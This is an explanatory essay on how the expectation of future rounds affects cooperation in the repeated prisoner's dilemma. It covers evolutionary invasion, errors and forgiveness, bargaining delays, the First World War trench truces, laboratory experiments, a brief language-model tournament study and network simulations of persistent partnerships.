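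A harmless variant rarely spreads that far by chance alone in a large population. In a population of N, a single such variant has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing everyone else, which is 1 percent when N is 100. Given enough time, however, some variant will succeed. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) traces the downfall of Tit for Tat to the same sequence, in which unconditional cooperators drift in and defectors then sweep through the population.

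Universal defection can break down in the same way. In a population of defectors, Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects too, so it earns the same score and can spread by chance. But it will cooperate with a partner who cooperates first. At w = 0.9, a lone Tit for Tat player gets 23.7 points from a Suspicious Tit for Tat player and 9 from an unconditional defector. It outscores the rest of the population once about 7 percent are playing Suspicious Tit for Tat, far less than the 44 percent that defectors needed to upset Tit for Tat.

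According to Graser and colleagues, every equilibrium of the repeated game is vulnerable to indirect invasion. In earlier simulations where players could not leave their partners, populations eventually moved away from every equilibrium they reached, and in reasonably large populations this always happened through indirect invasion. A high w can make periods of cooperation possible, but not permanent.

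Defectors who keep appearing can slow this decline. When one player in a hundred is a defector, a Tit for Tat player averages 29.8 points at w = 0.9 and an unconditional cooperator 29.7. The difference is small, but it puts players who never punish at a disadvantage. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* likewise finds that mutation, the random appearance of different strategies, can promote cooperation in the infinitely repeated game.

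### Mistakes

So far the players have always carried out their strategies correctly. The table shows what happens if the first player defects by accident in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the first player's move given first. A contrite player follows Tit for Tat but does not retaliate when punished for their own mistake.

| Round | Both play Tit for Tat | Both play contrite Tit for Tat |
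|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D (by mistake), C | D (by mistake), C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

After one mistaken defection, two ordinary Tit for Tat players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, and their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting until someone makes a third. Over a very long game they spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves, so they average (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 2.25 points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would do as well. Rarer mistakes delay this result but don't change the long-run average.

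A high w deters deliberate defection, but it also makes the game longer on average, which gives the players more opportunities to defect by mistake. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, two players have an 82 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without an error. Over 289 rounds, the expected length of a game in Axelrod's second tournament, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

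One remedy is generosity, which means occasionally cooperating after the partner has defected. Per Molander calculated in 1985 how often players can do this without encouraging exploitation. With very patient players, the limit is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The first expression concerns a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation. The partner gains 2 points but loses an average of 3(1 − g) in the next round if the generous player forgives with probability g, so defecting is unprofitable as long as g is at most one third. The second expression concerns a partner who always defects. This partner averages 1 + 4g points, which is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if g is at most one half. With the standard payoffs, the limit on g is therefore one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25 percent, which does not follow from its own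 formula. After a mistake, two players who forgive at the one-third rate retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives.

At lower values of w, players can safely forgive less, because their partner gives less weight to punishment in the next round. The limit on forgiveness is about 26 percent at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 2/3, where Tit for Tat only just deters defection. A longer future makes mistakes more likely, but it also lets players safely forgive a larger share of them.

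Robert Sugden proposed a remedy for players who know when they have made a mistake, even if their partners do not. Such a player can atone by accepting punishment without retaliating, as in the right-hand column of the table. The partner does not need to be generous, and each player loses only 1 point over the two affected rounds. But this contrition does not help when a player misperceives a move. If a player wrongly thinks the partner has defected and retaliates, neither knows a mistake has occurred, so neither sees a reason to atone. Generosity works in both cases because it does not depend on who was at fault.

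Neither remedy suits every environment. When Christian Donninger ran a tournament in which each move had a 10 percent chance of changing, Tit for Tat finished sixth out of 21. The more forgiving Tit for Two Tats did better, and so did two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how responsive its partner has been. But if errors are frequent enough, generosity stops making sense. A partner whose moves go wrong half the time is in effect choosing at random, and the best response to random play is to defect.

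Mistakes can also make a strategy more stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument relied on differences between strategies that never affect how the established players treat one another. If every move may go wrong, every possible situation will occasionally arise, and players who respond badly will lose points. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always Defect satisfies this condition. Contrite Tit for Tat can too if w is high enough, so mistakes can stabilize either cooperation or defection.

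In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) report a result that favours cooperation more clearly. They studied patient players who rarely make mistakes, in populations where better-scoring strategies become more common. They looked for strategies that take over from a wide range of starting populations, whichever other strategies are present. Strategies that never forgive cannot do this, and symmetric strategies that can do it cooperate. But these strategies may not take over a population that starts outside that range.

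### Choosing the terms

In the standard game, both players can cooperate in a round in only one way, which gives them equal scores. Governments negotiating a treaty can usually choose among many agreements. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a longer future makes agreements easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for the agreement it prefers.

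Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states must choose between two agreements, each favouring a different state. Both lose something until they agree, and the first to give in accepts the other's preferred terms. In the second phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agreement sets the payoffs for mutual cooperation. They enforce the agreement with Grim Trigger. As Axelrod described, the more the states care about the future, the more agreements they can enforce.

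Bargaining becomes difficult when the future matters enough to make both agreements enforceable, because the players can then argue over which one to choose. If they could enforce only one, they would have nothing to argue about, and if they could enforce neither, they would have no reason to bargain seriously.

Suppose that the better agreement is worth 1 unit a year more than the worse one, whose value is zero, and that having no agreement costs the two states c₁ and c₂ units a year. Let r be the rate at which they discount later payoffs, so that a lower r means a longer shadow of the future. If neither state gives in at the start, the expected delay is

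1/(r(c₁ + c₂)).

With costs of 5 units each, the delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, two years at 5 percent, and ten years at 1 percent. It grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. A patient state values the better agreement more because the benefits last, and it loses less by waiting because it values next year's benefits almost as highly as this year's. Each state has a reason to keep waiting unless it thinks the other is unlikely to give in soon. In equilibrium, both therefore concede more slowly as they become more patient.

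Fearon found the same relationship when each state is uncertain of the other's costs. A state can then hold out to show that it can tolerate delay. But the result depends on how states bargain. If they can propose any division of the benefits and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. With private information, only some equilibria have long delays. Fearon also does not expect delay in every case. In the example with a 10 percent discount rate, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium.

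Negotiations often stall over who should make concessions. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little evidence that fear of cheating hampered economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit. Enforcement still matters, because governments are less likely to negotiate seriously when they think an agreement could not be enforced. Fearon points out that studies of serious negotiations therefore tend to leave out cases where fear of cheating is the main obstacle.

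Duncan Snidal suggested in 1985 that a longer shadow of the future might make states care more about how they divide the benefits, but he thought the stability of cooperation would usually matter more. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models another way repetition can do harm. Two sides repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes, and a side that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting the same share. This matters more to the other side when further rounds are likely, so the model predicts less efficient outcomes as repetition becomes more probable.

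Fearon's objection concerns which agreement the parties reach, and when, rather than whether they can keep it. He accepts that enforcement requires a long enough future, so his argument does not change the thresholds for w. But it counts against the broader claim that a longer future always leads to more cooperation, because the parties go without the benefits of cooperation while they hold out.

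The time available for bargaining can also differ from the time an agreement will last. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the US executive's authority to negotiate expired. The deadline gave them less reason to hold out, but it did not shorten the time they could benefit from the agreement.

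## Do people cooperate more when they expect to meet again?

When w is high, cooperation and defection can both be equilibria, so we cannot tell from theory alone which people will choose. Axelrod's main historical evidence was trench warfare in the First World War. Economists have since run laboratory experiments in which they set w themselves and record how often people cooperate.

### The trench truces

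Axelrod took the history from a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had read diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, as well as some French and German material. Soldiers in quiet sectors practised what they called "live and let live". They aimed to miss, left the enemy's ration parties alone and fired at predictable times. In one place the British fired a shell so punctually at seven each evening that a few curious Germans crawled out beforehand to watch it burst.

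In Axelrod's analysis, the players are battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each can shoot to kill or deliberately avoid doing damage. Axelrod argued that doing damage was always the better choice in the short run, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters later ordered a major battle in the sector. This makes T greater than R, and P greater than S. But both battalions preferred quiet to an exchange of fire in which each lost men and neither gained an advantage, which makes R greater than P.

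The war began with rapid movement and heavy losses, and truces appeared once the lines settled. In November 1914, a British unit that collected its food after dark found that the Germans stayed quiet at that hour, probably because they were collecting theirs. Within a few nights the ration parties were laughing and talking on the way back. The following summer, a soldier observed that his side could easily shell the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then cut off British rations too. This threat mattered because both sides expected to be in the same place the next day.

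About every eight days, a battalion in the front line swapped places with one resting behind it, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to the new ones. "You leave 'im alone; 'e'll leave you alone," one experienced soldier said of the Germans. Units also made sure that the enemy did not mistake restraint for weakness. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and troops often answered a serious breach with two or three times as much fire.

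Senior officers on both sides wanted the truces to stop. They court-martialled several soldiers over open agreements, but they could not easily tell whether a man was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and two hundred men would attack an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it, and they came back with either prisoners or casualties. The other side would retaliate at an unpredictable time. Headquarters also controlled the scale of the response, so the battalions could no longer let the fighting die down. According to Axelrod, this destroyed the truces, although the British command had begun the raids mainly to show the French that it was doing its share.

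### Did soldiers gain anything by shooting?

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology* (2008), argued that these soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who fires gives away his position, so he may hold his fire simply to stay alive. *When do stories work* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) describes a stable situation in which both sides stay down in their trenches and do not shoot until their commanders force them to. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made a similar argument in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

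Gelman's objection is, in effect, that T, the payoff for shooting at an enemy who holds his fire, was lower than R, the payoff for mutual restraint. Suppose T is 2 points instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. If the enemy holds his fire, a soldier gets 3 points by doing the same and 2 by shooting. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the two sides will never meet again, and w isn't needed to explain it. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) accepted the objection and concluded that the puzzle is why the soldiers fought.

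Some evidence is hard to reconcile with this. Soldiers in quiet sectors relied on the enemy not to take easy opportunities to shoot. A British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, men also fried bacon and sausages over fires whose smoke would have drawn shots on an active front. If nobody had anything to gain from shooting, it is also unclear why units put so much effort into showing that they could retaliate.

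The artillery's restraint is even harder for Gelman to explain. Gunners were much less vulnerable to retaliation than the infantry, so concern for their own safety does not fully explain it. The infantry tried to keep them from firing. Soldiers greeted a new artillery observer by saying they hoped he would not start trouble, and a German artilleryman recalled that the infantry gave his unit any delicacies they could spare.

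However, Axelrod's argument that T exceeded R is only a few sentences long, and it concerns the battalion. The battalion might benefit from a weaker enemy in some future battle, but the man who fires takes the risk immediately. A battalion could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while most of its riflemen were not. But a soldier whose officers punish inactivity has something to gain from firing even if hitting a German does him no good.

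The timing of the truces does not settle the question either, because when the armies stopped moving, the same units began to face each other for long periods and also gained trenches to hide in. Raids fit both accounts too, since Axelrod holds that they took away the battalions' ability to reciprocate and Gelman that they were one way commanders made unwilling men fight.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, checked Axelrod's chapter against Ashworth's book and found that long contact cannot explain why some sectors were quiet and most were not, because it was common along the whole front. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. His explanation relies heavily on the difference between elite units, which had their own attitudes and incentives, and ordinary ones. Almost all truces were between ordinary units. Raids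 were only one of several causes of the truces' collapse, along with tunnelling under enemy trenches and conflicts between front-line soldiers and other troops.

Northcott and Alexandrova add that two Tit for Tat players would never have broken a truce, whereas soldiers often did. The truces survived partly because soldiers came to see them as a moral matter. When a salvo interrupted one truce, a German climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reports this incident too, and says cooperation had changed the payoffs by making the two sides care about each other. But if the payoffs changed, the soldiers may no longer have been playing a prisoner's dilemma.

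Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the prisoner's dilemma does not explain the truces and that Ashworth's history does. They are right that Axelrod's model leaves out too much to account for where truces began and ended. But the soldiers' own words support the narrower point that they held back partly because they expected retaliation from people they would face again. We cannot tell from the trenches how much that expectation mattered, because nobody varied the length of contact while keeping everything else the same.

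### The first experiments

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found a way to do this in 1978. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew in advance. A laboratory session is so short that impatience makes little difference, so this probability is in effect w. The table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated in the first round, both in that experiment and in a larger one that the same researchers published in 1983. The figures come from Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005).

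| Chance of another round | Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | Murnighan and Roth, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 37% |
| 89.5% | 36% | 29% |

In the first experiment, which had 121 participants, cooperation rose steadily as the chance of the game continuing increased. In the second, which had 252 participants and used 12 sets of payoffs, cooperation was lower at the highest chance of continuing than at the middle one.

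Dal Bó points out two flaws that make both results hard to interpret. First, participants played against the experimenter, who followed either Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger, so they were learning about a fixed rule rather than other people. Second, the researchers did not pay participants in proportion to their points. In Dal Bó's view, this turned the experiment into a constant-sum game, in which one person can gain only what another loses. This removes the main reason to cooperate, that both players can end up better off.

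Other early results were also modest. In 1994 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied contributions to a shared fund by people who did not know what contributing cost the others. A 90 percent chance of another round raised the contribution rate only from 29 to 40 percent. Their game was more complicated than a prisoner's dilemma, and they suggested that repetition might have a larger effect in a simpler one.

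### Random endings and fixed endings

In Dal Bó's own experiment, published in 2005, people played simple prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computers. They earned a dollar for every 200 points, plus five dollars for attending. No two people met in more than one game, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that nothing a participant did in one game could affect how later partners behaved.

In half the sessions, a randomly chosen participant rolled a die in public to decide whether each game would continue. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. Cooperation rose from 9 percent in single-round games to 38 percent when the chance was three quarters.

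That increase might have come from the length of the games rather than the shadow of the future, since a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average. In the other sessions, Dal Bó therefore told participants exactly how many rounds they would play, and matched that number to the average length of the random games. If only length mattered, a game of exactly four rounds should have produced about as much cooperation as one that lasted four rounds on average.

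Participants cooperated less when they knew the length of the game, starting in the first round, even though they could expect to play as many rounds as in the games with a random end. By the last round, their cooperation had fallen to about the level in single-round games. The difference grew as participants gained experience. In the games with a known end, more than 20 percent of choices were cooperative at first, but participants gradually learned to defect, while in some of the games with a random end they learned to cooperate.

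Even so, people cooperated at the start of games with a known end far more than backward induction predicts, as they had in earlier experiments with ten rounds. Dal Bó's explanation is that people in everyday life seldom know when their dealings with each other will end, and some of them bring their ordinary habits into the laboratory. Even a few such people can give the others a reason to cooperate for a while, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

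Dal Bó also tested whether the exact threshold matters, using two sets of payoffs with the same temptation and sucker's payoffs.

| | T | R | P | S | Lowest w at which Grim Trigger is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Second game | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 |

With a 50 percent chance of another round, steady mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of rounds in that game and in fewer than 3 percent in the first. The games are otherwise similar. In both, mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points more than mutual defection, although defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points more in the first game than in the second.

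This is good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the theory without working out the formula. It also shows that they can cooperate far less than an equilibrium allows. In the second game, the players could have cooperated in every round, but at least one of them defected more than four fifths of the time.

### Learning from many games

Participants in Dal Bó's experiment played at most ten games at each chance of another round, so they may not have had time to learn. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice. Each of the 266 New York University undergraduates in their experiment played between 23 and 77 repeated games with changing partners. The payoffs and the chance of another round stayed the same throughout a session.

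Defecting on a cooperator always earned 50 points, mutual defection 25, and cooperating with a defector 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round was one half or three quarters, giving six versions of the game. With a larger reward, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a lower chance of another round. The threshold for cooperation to be risk dominant is higher, but it also falls as the reward grows. Risk dominant here means that Grim Trigger does better than Always Defect against a partner equally likely to play either.

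| Reward for mutual cooperation | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Cooperation was not an equilibrium when the reward was 32 points and the chance of continuing was 50 percent. In that version, it declined with practice until it was about as rare as in single-round games. Cooperation was an equilibrium in the other five versions, but in some of them it stayed low no matter how many games people played.

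When cooperation was risk dominant as well, it increased on average as participants gained experience. But it fell in several of these sessions and was still far from universal at the end. Participants cooperated at high rates only when the reward and the chance of another round were both large enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that economists should not assume that people will cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium.

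Practice also changed the effect of w. A higher chance of continuing did not always increase cooperation in the first game of a session, but it did across all the games. Many participants apparently had to see how partners reacted before the prospect of another round influenced them, which may help explain why the early experiments found so little effect.

One weakness of the design is that each session had only 12 to 20 people, paired at random by computer, so the same two often met again in a later game without knowing it. This could have given them a reason to cooperate beyond the current game. Dal Bó and Fréchette think it made little difference, because when cooperation was not an equilibrium, it still fell to single-round levels.

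### Why cooperation can stay low

Participants could not be sure that their partners would cooperate. In the version with a reward of 32 points and a 75 percent chance of another round, w is just above the equilibrium threshold of 0.72. Grim Trigger earns 3 points more on average than Always Defect against a partner who also plays Grim Trigger (128 versus 125), but 13 points less against a partner who always defects (87 versus 100).

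Cooperating therefore gains 3 points if the partner cooperates and loses 13 if the partner does not. It is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 81 percent sure that the partner will cooperate. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for the other versions.

| Reward | Chance of another round | Gain from cooperating if the partner plays Grim Trigger | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
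| 32 | 50% | −11 | never enough |
| 32 | 75% | 3 | 81% |
| 40 | 50% | 5 | 72% |
| 40 | 75% | 35 | 27% |
| 48 | 50% | 21 | 38% |
| 48 | 75% | 67 | 16% |

A higher w makes the possible gain larger but leaves the possible loss at 13 points. Cooperation is risk dominant in the three versions where people need less than 50 percent confidence to cooperate. A larger reward can also make up for a lower chance of continuing. People need much less confidence with a reward of 48 points and a 50 percent chance of continuing than with a reward of 32 points and a 75 percent chance.

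Learning can then lead a group toward either cooperation or defection. Suppose that half of the participants start with Grim Trigger and half with Always Defect. With a reward of 32 points and a 75 percent chance of another round, the cooperators average 107.5 points and the defectors 112.5. People who notice this will switch to defection, and each switch lowers the average score of those who still cooperate. With a reward of 40 points, the cooperators average 123.5 while the defectors still average 112.5, so experience encourages people to cooperate.

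In a small group, a few people can determine whether cooperation rises or falls. Suppose that 14 people play the version with a reward of 40 points and a 75 percent chance of another round. Defecting has the higher expected value if three of a player's 13 possible partners use Grim Trigger and the others always defect, but cooperating does if four use it. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation because one or two people happened to start differently. This may partly explain why cooperation fell in some sessions where it was risk dominant.

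### How well risk dominance predicts cooperation

In a 2007 study, Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo varied the sucker's payoff, which does not affect the Grim Trigger threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that this changed how much people cooperated, so the equilibrium condition alone could not explain the participants' behaviour. The result supports risk dominance but does not rule out an explanation based on the Tit for Tat threshold, which also depends on the sucker's payoff.

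*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) plots pooled data from an earlier review of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. In these results, too, the further w was above the risk-dominance threshold, the more often people cooperated in the first round of a game. First rounds are the best evidence because nobody has yet reacted to a partner's moves.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, analysed pooled data from many experiments and confirmed that people cooperate more when the game has no fixed end, and more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. But most people cooperated only when cooperation was a good choice even for someone quite unsure of what their partner would do. Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, and risk dominance is one measure of how much of it cooperation can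 withstand.

The equilibrium threshold also has some influence apart from risk dominance, even where cooperation is too risky for most people. In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, the risk-dominance threshold was two thirds in both games, so risk dominance alone would predict the same behaviour in each at a 50 percent chance of continuing. But mutual cooperation was more than six times as common in the game where it was an equilibrium. A player of that game had to be about 88 percent sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating was worth the risk, while in the other game no amount of confidence was enough.

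Real participants can also use strategies other than Grim Trigger and Always Defect, and may begin with different expectations of their partners. Risk dominance is therefore a guide to where cooperation becomes likely to grow, but it does not predict how much a particular group will cooperate.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested language models under the same kind of rule. They entered small models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic against ten well-known strategies, with the standard payoffs. The chance that a game would end after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent. The models often mentioned this chance when explaining their moves, and their results varied with it. Google's models adapted more to the conditions, while OpenAI's stayed highly cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. Payne and Alloui-Cros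 ran each tournament only once, so random variation may account for some of the differences.

### Partners who could not leave

In the human experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the researchers assigned partners and nobody could end a partnership early, so another round always meant another round with the same person. Participants whose partner defected could retaliate or put up with it, but they could not look for someone better, and defectors could not escape retaliation by switching partners.

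In an experiment that Dal Bó describes, John Duffy and Jack Ochs separated the effect of expecting more rounds from the effect of keeping the same partner. A long future had little effect unless partners stayed together. The chance of another round was 90 percent in both conditions, but lasting pairs cooperated 55 percent of the time, while people who got a random new partner after every round cooperated only 6 percent of the time. With experience, cooperation rose among the lasting pairs but not among the others.

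But Duffy and Ochs compared lasting partnerships with ones that they ended themselves, regardless of how the partners had behaved. Outside the laboratory, people more often leave a partner because that partner has let them down. The freedom to leave could protect cooperators from repeated exploitation, or it could let defectors collect the temptation payoff from one newcomer after another. Experiments with assigned partners cannot show which effect is stronger, and neither can evidence from the trenches, where battalions could not choose a different enemy.

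## Persistent patterns of interaction: the simulations of Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod

The laboratory experiments study pairs of people who interact repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues wanted to explain cooperation in larger groups, such as trading pits, universities and legislatures, where interactions may be brief, strategies change, and members join and leave. Norms can last in such groups even though many members avoid the burden of enforcing them.

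Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod's explanation, context preservation, draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described social structure as patterns of interaction that continue over time. Several researchers, including Axelrod in 1984, had already found that simulated players cooperate more when each has a fixed place on a grid and plays only with its neighbours. Cohen and colleagues wanted to know which property of the grid increased cooperation, because real social networks share some of its properties and lack others.

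### The model

The simulated population has 256 players. In each period, every player picks four others and plays a four-round prisoner's dilemma with each of them, using the standard payoffs. Since the others pick partners too, a player has eight games a period on average. Three probabilities make up a strategy:

- **y** is the chance of cooperating in the first round of a game.
- **p** is the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated.
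- **q** is the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected.

Written in this order, Tit for Tat is (1, 1, 0), Always Defect is (0, 0, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1, 1). A player with the strategy (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) usually cooperates and overlooks one defection in five. No strategy depends on the round number, so players can't plan to defect in the last round. At the start, the players' values of p and q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and y equals p.

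After each period, players compare their average score per round with that of their best-scoring partner, and copy that partner's strategy if the partner did better. One time in ten, a player misjudges which of the two did better. In a second kind of error, each of the three probabilities has a 10 percent chance of changing at random, whether or not the player has copied anyone. These changes can be large, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In each period, about 27 percent of players therefore have at least one probability altered, so cooperation has to persist despite a constant supply of new strategies.

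Each run lasts 2,500 periods. Cohen and colleagues did 30 runs for each way of matching players, starting each with different random numbers.

Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod describe four rounds as too short for the ordinary shadow of the future to work effectively. Their appendix, however, equates this length with a w of 0.75, which is above the thresholds for both Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat. The shadow of the future is therefore weak in this model but not absent. Because every game has the same length, it cannot explain differences in cooperation between ways of matching players.

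### What happened when partners stayed the same

The table shows the results published in 2001. A population counts as highly cooperative when it averages more than 2.3 points a round. The mean payoff covers the last 1,000 periods, and the last column shows the share of time a population was highly cooperative after first becoming so.

| Who plays whom | Runs that became highly cooperative | Mean payoff per round | Time spent highly cooperative afterwards |
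|---|---|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 30% | 1.091 | 1.5% |
| Fixed neighbours on a lattice | 100% | 2.557 | 99.7% |
| Fixed random partners, four each | 100% | 2.575 | 99.5% |
| Fixed random partners, unequal numbers | 100% | 2.480 | 94.2% |
| The same, with 10% replaced each period | 100% | 2.385 | 84.4% |
| The same, with 30% replaced each period | 100% | 2.100 | 40.2% |
| The same, with 50% replaced each period | 93% | 1.257 | 6.1% |

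When players got new partners every period, the mean payoff was barely above the 1 point that each player gets when everyone always defects. Nine of the 30 populations became highly cooperative at some point, but only very briefly. On the lattice, a 16 by 16 grid whose opposite edges join, all 30 populations became highly cooperative and then stayed that way almost all the time. Fixed partners chosen at random sustained cooperation just as well.

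In the last three rows, a random stranger takes a fixed partner's place for one period only, and the original partner can return in the next. A pairing continues from one period to the next only if the fixed partner is present in both, so about 81 percent of pairings continue with 10 percent replacement, 49 percent with 30 percent replacement, and 25 percent with 50 percent replacement. Cooperation held up well at 10 percent replacement and collapsed at 50 percent. At 30 percent, a typical population alternated between long stretches of cooperation and long stretches of defection.

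### Separating persistence from clustering

Players on a lattice keep the same partners, but their contacts also overlap. For example, a player's northern and eastern neighbours both also neighbour the player to the north-east. A good strategy might spread more easily among players whose contacts overlap like this. The lattice also gives each player exactly four partners and two games with each, while players with new random partners usually meet about eight different players once each.

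To find out which of these differences mattered, Cohen and colleagues gave each player four randomly chosen partners to keep for the whole run. These players had as many partners and games as those on the lattice, and kept their partners just as long, but their contacts hardly overlapped. The mean payoff was 2.575, compared with 2.557 on the lattice. When they also let the number of partners vary, the mean fell only to 2.480. Keeping the same partners was therefore enough to produce most of the difference between 1.091 and 2.557.

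The overlap disappeared in the random networks. On a lattice, the number of players exactly d steps away is 4d, so 16 players are four steps away. In a very large random network, the number is 4 × 3^(d−1), or 108 at four steps, because each new contact leads to three more players. A typical random network in the simulation had only about 75 players at that distance because the population was limited to 256.

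Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found a problem with Cohen and colleagues' conclusion about clustering. Clustering is usually measured as the probability that two of a player's partners are also partners of each other. On a lattice with four neighbours that probability is zero, because no two of a player's neighbours are next to each other. Contacts on the lattice form squares but no triangles. Cohen and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that cooperation does not need the overlaps a square lattice provides, but it cannot show how much clustering would add.

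Roca and colleagues tested this with one-round games among 10,000 players, who either always cooperated or always defected. They compared lattices with four, six and eight neighbours with random networks in which everyone had the same number of partners. In the lattices, the chance that two of a player's partners are also partners of each other is 40 percent with six neighbours and about 43 percent with eight. When players copied their best-scoring neighbour, as they do in the model of Cohen and colleagues, the lattice and the random network produced similar levels of cooperation with four neighbours, but the lattice produced considerably more with six or eight. Under other copying rules, neither kind of network increased cooperation much in the prisoner's dilemma.

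Clustering can help cooperation because a player who copies a cooperator is likely to have other cooperators as partners too. In a random network, the copier is linked to the cooperator it copied, but its other partners come from elsewhere in the network and may well be defectors.

*Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a stronger role for clustering in a game where players choose how much to invest in cooperation. Cooperation survived up to an average of about 150 partners per player in clustered networks, but only up to about 20 in random networks. This is compatible with the 2001 result, since four partners are far below either limit, though the two games are too different for an exact comparison. However, *The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) compared networks that differed only in clustering and found that cooperation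 did not increase steadily with clustering.

Cohen and colleagues claimed that lasting partnerships could sustain cooperation without clustering, and the results from the random networks support this. They also reported small positive effects of clustering in other experiments.

### How cooperation starts

Every population begins with the same average score of 2.25 points a round, because the initial mix of strategies makes all four combinations of moves equally common. The average then drops quickly because players who rarely cooperate do best against a random mix of strategies, and others copy them. Soon most players defect and answer defection with defection. Populations with lasting partners then recover, while those with changing partners usually do not.

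Random errors keep producing a few players who are willing to cooperate. Cohen and colleagues considered what happens when two of them meet by chance. Suppose both play Tit for Tat and each also meets seven constant defectors. They get 3 points a round from each other and an average of 0.75 from each defector, who exploits them in the first of four rounds. Their overall average is (3 + 7 × 0.75)/8, or 8.25/8. Defectors who meet only each other average 8/8. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the 14 defectors who had met one of the pair would copy it, apart from the occasional error.

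This step does not work with the payoffs Cohen and colleagues use. A defector gets 8 points from a Tit for Tat player over the four rounds, or 2 a round. The 14 defectors who met one of the pair therefore average 9/8 a round, which is more than the pair's 8.25/8, so they have no reason to copy it. A Tit for Tat player who meets two others among eight partners does better, averaging 10.5/8. Two Tit for Tat players also average 10.5/8 if everyone has four partners and plays each of them twice, while a defector who plays one of them twice averages 10/8. So cooperation can spread from a chance meeting, but a single pair is not enough when each player has eight different partners. Cohen and colleagues offered their calculation only to explain the simulation results, which do not depend on it.

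### How it breaks down and recovers

Once many players cooperate, random errors raise q in some of them, which lets defectors invade indirectly. Suppose a constant defector meets two unconditional cooperators and six Tit for Tat players. It gets 5 points a round from each unconditional cooperator and 2 from each Tit for Tat player, an average of 22/8, or 2.75. A Tit for Tat player who meets this defector and seven cooperators averages (0.75 + 7 × 3)/8, just under 2.72, and an unconditional cooperator averages less, so the defector outscores everyone it meets. If it met only one unconditional cooperator and seven Tit for Tat players, it would average 2.375 and outscore none of the Tit for Tat players.

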